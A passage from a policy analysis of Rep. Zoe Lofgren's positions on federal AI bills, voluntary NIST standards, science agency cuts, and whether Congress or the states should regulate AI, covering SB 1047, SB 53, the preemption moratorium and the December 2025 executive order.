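- The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (35–0) would support standards for detecting AI-generated content and showing where content came from. Its backers include Adobe and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Office of Rep. Foushee (2026).
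- The Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (34–1) would improve how the government and industry measure the electricity and water that data centers use.

Although the votes were nearly unanimous, members disagreed over what the committee could vote on. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Lofgren complained that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and kept others from coming up by threatening to drop a bill. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the energy bill if she offered an amendment to have NIST study how data centers affect nearby communities. Babin replied that members should never assume the committee would consider an idea just because somebody proposed it.

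The committee's history supports part of Lofgren's complaint. One failed amendment would have allowed up to eight centers of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. Another would have written into law the NSF's ExpandAI program, which helps start AI research at colleges that have little of it. The committee had approved both ideas by voice vote in 2024, and Lucas had co-sponsored the second, but by 2026 there was less agreement even on measures that imposed no regulation.

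### Lofgren's bill on telling people they are talking to AI

The day before the markup, Lofgren introduced the Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act. It would have NIST bring together experts from universities, civil society, industry and federal agencies to work out when a company should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, what the notice should say and how often it should appear. It would not require anyone to give notice. Lofgren said that Americans should sometimes know whether they are dealing with a person, but that "one-size-fits-all labels" tend to confuse people or go unread (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices*, 2026). At the markup, she offered and then withdrew an amendment to add a pilot on user disclosure to the bill on deceptive AI.

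The concern about labels, familiar from cookie banners, is a stronger reason to test a notice's wording than to delay requiring one. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, and a legislature can improve a clumsy notice later. The case for waiting was much stronger with SB 1047, which by Lofgren's account risked driving open models off the market, whereas a bad label wastes a little of users' attention.

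### What has happened since June

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two binding AI safety bills through the Senate, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. The CREATE AI Act would lapse for the second time. If Lofgren becomes chair, she could quickly bring all of these bills back to the committee and allow votes on the amendments that Babin's side kept out, but she could not schedule a vote of the full House, where the bills have stalled.

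### Cuts and grant changes at the science agencies

Most of these bills assign work to the NSF or NIST, and Lofgren argues that the administration is damaging those agencies. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, delivered in July 2026 with Kratsios as the witness, Lofgren (2026) cited an Association of American Universities finding that major research universities accepted 15% fewer PhD applicants for fall 2026 than a year earlier. The drop was 17% for international students and 13% for Americans. She also said agencies were canceling grants midway and delaying awards for months after reviewers had approved them.

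Visa policy could explain much of the fall among international students, but not the fall among Americans. Universities that doubt their grants will arrive have a reason to admit fewer people, although the admissions figures alone can't separate this effect from other budget pressures. The effect on AI policy would be delayed, because a student turned away in 2026 would have been ready to evaluate models or work at NIST in about 2031.

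Lofgren also challenged the Trump administration over control of NSF funding. She said the president had asked for a $3 billion cut to the agency in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, and that Congress refused and kept funding close to its 2024 level. In fact, the Biden administration wrote the 2025 request, and the 2026 request sought a cut of about $5 billion. But she is right that the Trump administration wanted a deep cut and that Congress rejected it. She then cited reports that the administration was taking up to 30% of the funds of each NSF research directorate for its own priorities, which she called "entirely illegal".

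In September the NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, described how the agency was carrying out Kratsios's plan for science and the White House's research priorities for fiscal 2028. Lofgren replied in *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) that neither Stone nor Kratsios had the authority to make such changes without Congress.

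The administration argues that American science needed changing. In a speech at the National Academy of Sciences in May 2025, Kratsios said that decades of rising budgets had not brought a matching rise in discoveries, and that what the government funds matters more than how much it spends. Many scientists who oppose the cuts would accept part of that argument. But it doesn't rebut Lofgren's legal point, because a president who thinks the money is going to the wrong research can ask Congress to move it. Whether the NSF broke the law depends on how tightly Congress tied the funds to particular fields, since an agency usually has some freedom within a broad account. Lofgren therefore wants future laws to be more specific.

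Her AI program could benefit, because AI is one of the White House's priorities and money taken from other fields might support AI research. But an NSF that can redirect nearly a third of a directorate's budget could also redirect NAIRR's, and a statute that creates NAIRR without protecting its funds would not prevent that.

On December 1, 2026, the committee's research and technology subcommittee took up AI and research again, hearing from the mathematician Terence Tao, the chief technology officer of a drug-design company, the head of a space-biology company and the head of a group called A11yVets. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) includes opening statements by Babin and Obernolte but none by Lofgren. At the January hearing on the AI Action Plan, Lofgren had said she was "truly excited" about AI's potential to raise productivity and speed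 up innovation, then discussed its harms.

### Voluntary standards and the case for measuring first

A developer could ignore all of these bills without breaking the law, and some supporters like them for that reason. Jim Baird, the Indiana Republican who wrote the AI Development Practices Act, promised in 2024 that NIST's guidelines would have "no force of law behind them", and Lucas praised all nine bills for imposing no burdensome requirements. Critics of voluntary standards worry that the developers most likely to follow a guideline are the careful ones, and that a careless developer under pressure to release a model can skip it.

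Lofgren replied to Baird at the markup that the bill was indeed "not a regulatory measure at this point", but that some regulation might be needed later and NIST's work would have to inform it. Both parties voted for the same text, though many Republicans see the standards as a substitute for regulation and Lofgren sees them as preparation for it. This helps explain why the bills win such large majorities, and why those votes are weak evidence of whether Congress would agree to regulation.

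Her reply is convincing for some of the bills. Congress can't sensibly order developers to keep a model's dangerous abilities below some level until somebody can measure them, and a testing center with a secure budget would do that work. Voluntary standards can also become harder to avoid over time, because agencies can write them into contracts, insurers can insist on them, and courts can ask why a company ignored them. The reply is much weaker for the flaw database, because a duty to report break-ins doesn't have to wait for better evaluations. The program was more likely kept voluntary for political reasons, since a mandatory version would have lost Republican votes and might have drawn in other committees.

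The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, shows what the second step could look like. Part of the broader Great American AI Act, it would provide for audits of frontier developers and for transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors evidently thought measurement was good enough to give auditors something to check.

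Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a law requiring it. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and on September 29 leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, as Lau and colleagues reported. The pause shows that a voluntary measure can require a real sacrifice from a company, but OpenAI chose when the pause began and ended.

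Measuring AI safety before regulating takes time, and Congress has been slow to pass bills supporting that work. Lofgren told the committee in September 2024 that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill before it would help. Two years later, the House had still not voted on the bill's successor. NIST's testers kept working in the meantime, but with a small budget and without a dedicated statute. In her statements at the two markups, Lofgren did not say how good the measurements would have to be before Congress should act on them. Without such a standard, a member who opposes all regulation can vote for every one of these bills and keep asking for more research.

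## Statements on whether Congress or the states should regulate AI

On August 15, 2024, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, which the legislature had not yet passed. The other signers were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, they acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, but wrote that this one would create risks for California's economy "with very little public safety benefit". Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, answered that Congress, apart from banning TikTok, had "passed no major technology regulation since computers used floppy disks".

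Lofgren has commented several times on whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Her answer has depended largely on whether she thought Congress was writing any rules of its own.

### The case for federal rules in 2024

Four days after the letter to Newsom, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly. Wiener had just agreed to amend the bill by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue a developer that had not yet caused harm. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the changes, particularly a new requirement for public reporting, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill.

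Lofgren and Eshoo thought that states should defer to Congress on subjects where "the federal interest is substantial", and that SB 1047 dealt with such a subject. They pointed out that in other cases they had defended state law against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, including California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act.

They argued that if California restricted the release of modified open models, someone in another state could still publish one and Californians could download it. They therefore expected the bill to do little to stop people from using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They also wrote that the federal government would be responsible for negotiating AI rules with other countries.

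The point about downloads applies well to a hobbyist in Nevada who does no business in California. It is weaker for the large developers that SB 1047 mainly covered, because they would find it hard to give up their Californian customers. A federal law would have the same gap at the national border, since people in Ohio can download a model published in China.

Lofgren welcomed Newsom's veto in September 2024. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), from the House Science Committee Democrats, she called AI risk "an issue that should be handled at the federal level" and said that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance". But her committee's AI bills that month would not have bound developers, and Wiener's doubts about Congress have held up better than her optimism. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties were still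 asking their leaders to take up AI safety legislation, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### The ten-year moratorium and the September 2025 hearing

In 2025 the debate shifted from one California bill to whether states could regulate AI at all. Lofgren has taken a clear public position on only one of the four main measures since then.

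| Measure | Effect on state AI law | Lofgren's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May 2025 | States could not enforce most AI laws for a decade | No known statement naming it |
| SB 53, September 2025 | California sets rules for the largest developers | Did not name it in her September 2025 or January 2026 remarks |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal agencies sue states and withhold funds | Unlawful; Congress should pass a federal standard |
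| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Congress preempts state laws on AI development for three years | No known statement |

The House passed the moratorium 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, in a large budget bill, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws and put no federal rules in their place. A group of California House members objected in a June letter to Senate leaders. They argued that the text also covered "automated decision making systems", a term that could include almost any computer processing, and that it would stop a state from setting safeguards on the AI its own schools buy (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). The Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1.

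*AI at a Crossroads* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) records Lofgren objecting to the subtitle of a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on September 18, 2025, "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", and replying that California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. These remarks are more useful than her vote against the budget bill, which shows little about her view of the moratorium because the bill also dealt with taxes and health care and every House Democrat voted against it.

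Lofgren said that Wiener's bill had "overreached" on national security, and that the European Union's attempt to micromanage how AI systems work was "doomed to failure". She agreed with a witness, David Bray of the Stimson Center, that updating existing laws for particular fields was more practical than sweeping new regulation. But she called proposals to "simply preempt while we have nothing put together now" problematic, and said that some subjects properly belong to the states. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, said he completely agreed that Congress needed to act, and that preemption without a solution "would not be well received".

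Lofgren also thought Congress needed a bipartisan AI task force before it could write a national standard, and she wanted the speaker to bring back the one from the previous Congress. She thought Congress needed NIST's technical work too, but doubted the agency could do what was expected of it after cuts by the administration's Department of Government Efficiency.

### One national law or fifty state laws

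Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, made the best argument for preemption at the hearing. He asked how a company could release a single model if one state required no testing, another required tests in 27 areas, and a third required 35. Neil Richards, a law professor who opposed broad preemption, conceded that this would be "very challenging". But it would be more a burden than a conflict, because a developer could satisfy all three states by running every test on both lists, 62 at most. State laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking another, for example if one state required a model to refuse a request that another required it to answer.

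Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argued that even a sensible state law on training would govern the whole country, because developers don't train a separate model for each state. In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo had nearly the opposite worry, that a state law would not reach far enough. Both can be right, because California can influence how a large company trains a model it sells everywhere but has little power over someone outside the state who modifies an open model.

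Frazier's evidence on cost supports his argument less well. He cited research suggesting that changing a privacy policy might cost a startup $6,000 in legal fees, out of about $55,000 in monthly resources. Few startups train frontier models, so the state AI laws that affect most startups would be rules on how businesses use AI, which Frazier would leave to the states.

On the other side, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, compared AI with child labor and pollution. Congress eventually passed national laws on both, but it did not void the state laws before deciding what to do. Richards said he could not think of a precedent for that. Another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, had mentioned at least a partial precedent in his testimony, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access without creating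 a federal tax. But the act is weak support for an AI moratorium, because preventing states from regulating chatbots may leave people exposed to harm, while preventing them from taxing internet access reduces their revenue.

Preempting state laws before passing a federal one would also change the bargaining in Congress, though the two sides disagree about how. Defending the moratorium in May 2025, Jay Obernolte said that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had blocked a national privacy law for that reason, IAPP reported. His argument implies that the longer states regulate, the harder it becomes to pass a federal law. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, told the September hearing that some AI companies wanted preemption because they could then keep Congress from acting. Obernolte's concern is reasonable, but Ross's seems more serious, because a patchwork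 of state laws gives companies a reason to support a national law, and preemption would remove that reason.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists some of the framework's required contents, including independent assessments, an incident response plan, and cybersecurity protections for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers must also publish a report on a new frontier model's capabilities and risk assessments before releasing it.

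Several members and witnesses discussed SB 53 at the September hearing, eleven days before Newsom signed it. Frazier, a critic of state regulation, called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen. Lofgren spoke at the hearing but did not mention the bill. The law includes public reporting, whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, all of which she and Eshoo had supported in SB 1047. She could support these provisions and still think that Congress should be the one to pass them.

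Khanna and Bera, who also signed the 2024 letter to Newsom, joined dozens of House Democrats in a November 2025 letter that called SB 53 "a common-sense framework" and opposed any new moratorium (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Members could therefore oppose SB 1047 and still support state regulation of frontier models. Lofgren's name is not on the November letter, but members miss such letters for many reasons.

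### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to sue states over AI laws they considered "onerous" and to limit those states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that the order exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and government purchases of AI. The order also told Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to draft recommendations for a federal law that would preempt state laws.

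Lofgren responded to Trump's executive order the same day, saying it "is not lawful" in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). She said that if Trump wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties in Congress to debate and pass a federal standard. She also accused congressional Republicans and the White House of being "missing in action" on AI legislation, though fifteen months earlier she had described Congress and the White House as acting on AI.

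Preemption normally works through a statute. Congress passes a law, and the Constitution makes it override any conflicting state law. Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. Either way, both chambers have voted, and judges have a text they can use to determine which state laws must give way.

California's AI laws remained in force after Trump signed the executive order, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. To remove one, the Justice Department has to sue and persuade a court that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or violates the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. The federal government can also pressure a state without a court ruling by withholding money, so a state might drop a valid AI law because it can't afford to lose a broadband grant.

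In her opening statement at the January 2026 hearing on the AI Action Plan, Lofgren said she objected to the order because it let the administration decide which state laws were too burdensome and where billions of dollars should go, when those decisions belonged to Congress and state legislatures. Her argument is strongest on the money. Congress provided it to expand broadband, and courts have generally held that only Congress can attach new conditions to federal grants. Her argument is weaker on the lawsuits, because the Justice Department may ask a court to strike down a state law, and the judge decides.

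She also said she was not there to defend every state AI law, and that Newsom had been right to veto some California bills. But without a federal framework, she wanted Congress to encourage states to experiment, and she cited Justice Louis Brandeis's description of states as laboratories of democracy. Frazier had warned in September that people forget the rest of that passage, in which Brandeis spoke of experiments without risk to the rest of the country.

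There was no federal framework in August 2024 either, when Lofgren asked California to hold back. One difference is that in 2024 she was arguing against a single bill and leaving the decision to California, while the order was meant to stop states from making such decisions. But her advice that states defer to Congress made sense only if Congress was likely to act, and by 2026 she no longer assumed it would.

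The White House has since made an argument close to hers. In a framework published in March 2026, it said states should not regulate AI development because AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Lofgren and Eshoo had also pointed to AI's national and international reach. But the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Lofgren complains that the administration does too little about AI's risks.

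### The Great American AI Act and the House Democratic commission

At the January hearing, Obernolte said he planned a Great American AI Act that would write the federal testing center into law. The draft he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026, was much broader. It ran to 269 pages, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years while creating federal requirements for frontier models. Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter to Newsom with Lofgren, was a co-sponsor.

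LawAI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The draft did offer something in exchange for preemption, so Lofgren's objection to preempting state laws with nothing in their place doesn't settle whether it offered enough. When she opened her committee's markup of ten AI bills three weeks later, she mentioned neither the draft nor preemption.

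The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft on the day it appeared. The commission is developing AI policy for the party to pursue with its new majority. Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer lead it, and Lofgren is a member because of her post on the science committee. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) quoted the commission as saying that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Lieu said the statement reflected only the commission's views, not those of party leaders or other House Democrats, so it is poor evidence of what Lofgren thinks. He promised to give Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026.

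The two camps agree that Congress should act soon, and Lieu and Foushee signed the September 2026 letter to House leaders alongside Obernolte and Trahan. The camps disagree over how much state law Congress should preempt. Republicans are also divided. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for a bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

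Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. Two House plans from November 2026 would keep stronger state laws, but it is not clear whether Lofgren supports either. She has defended a similar arrangement for air pollution, under which California may set stricter vehicle standards than the federal ones. But a minimum would not prevent the problem Lieu described, because each state could still add its own tests for the same model. In 2024 Lofgren thought states should defer to Congress on frontier models, but she has not said whether a federal law should allow states to add to its requirements.
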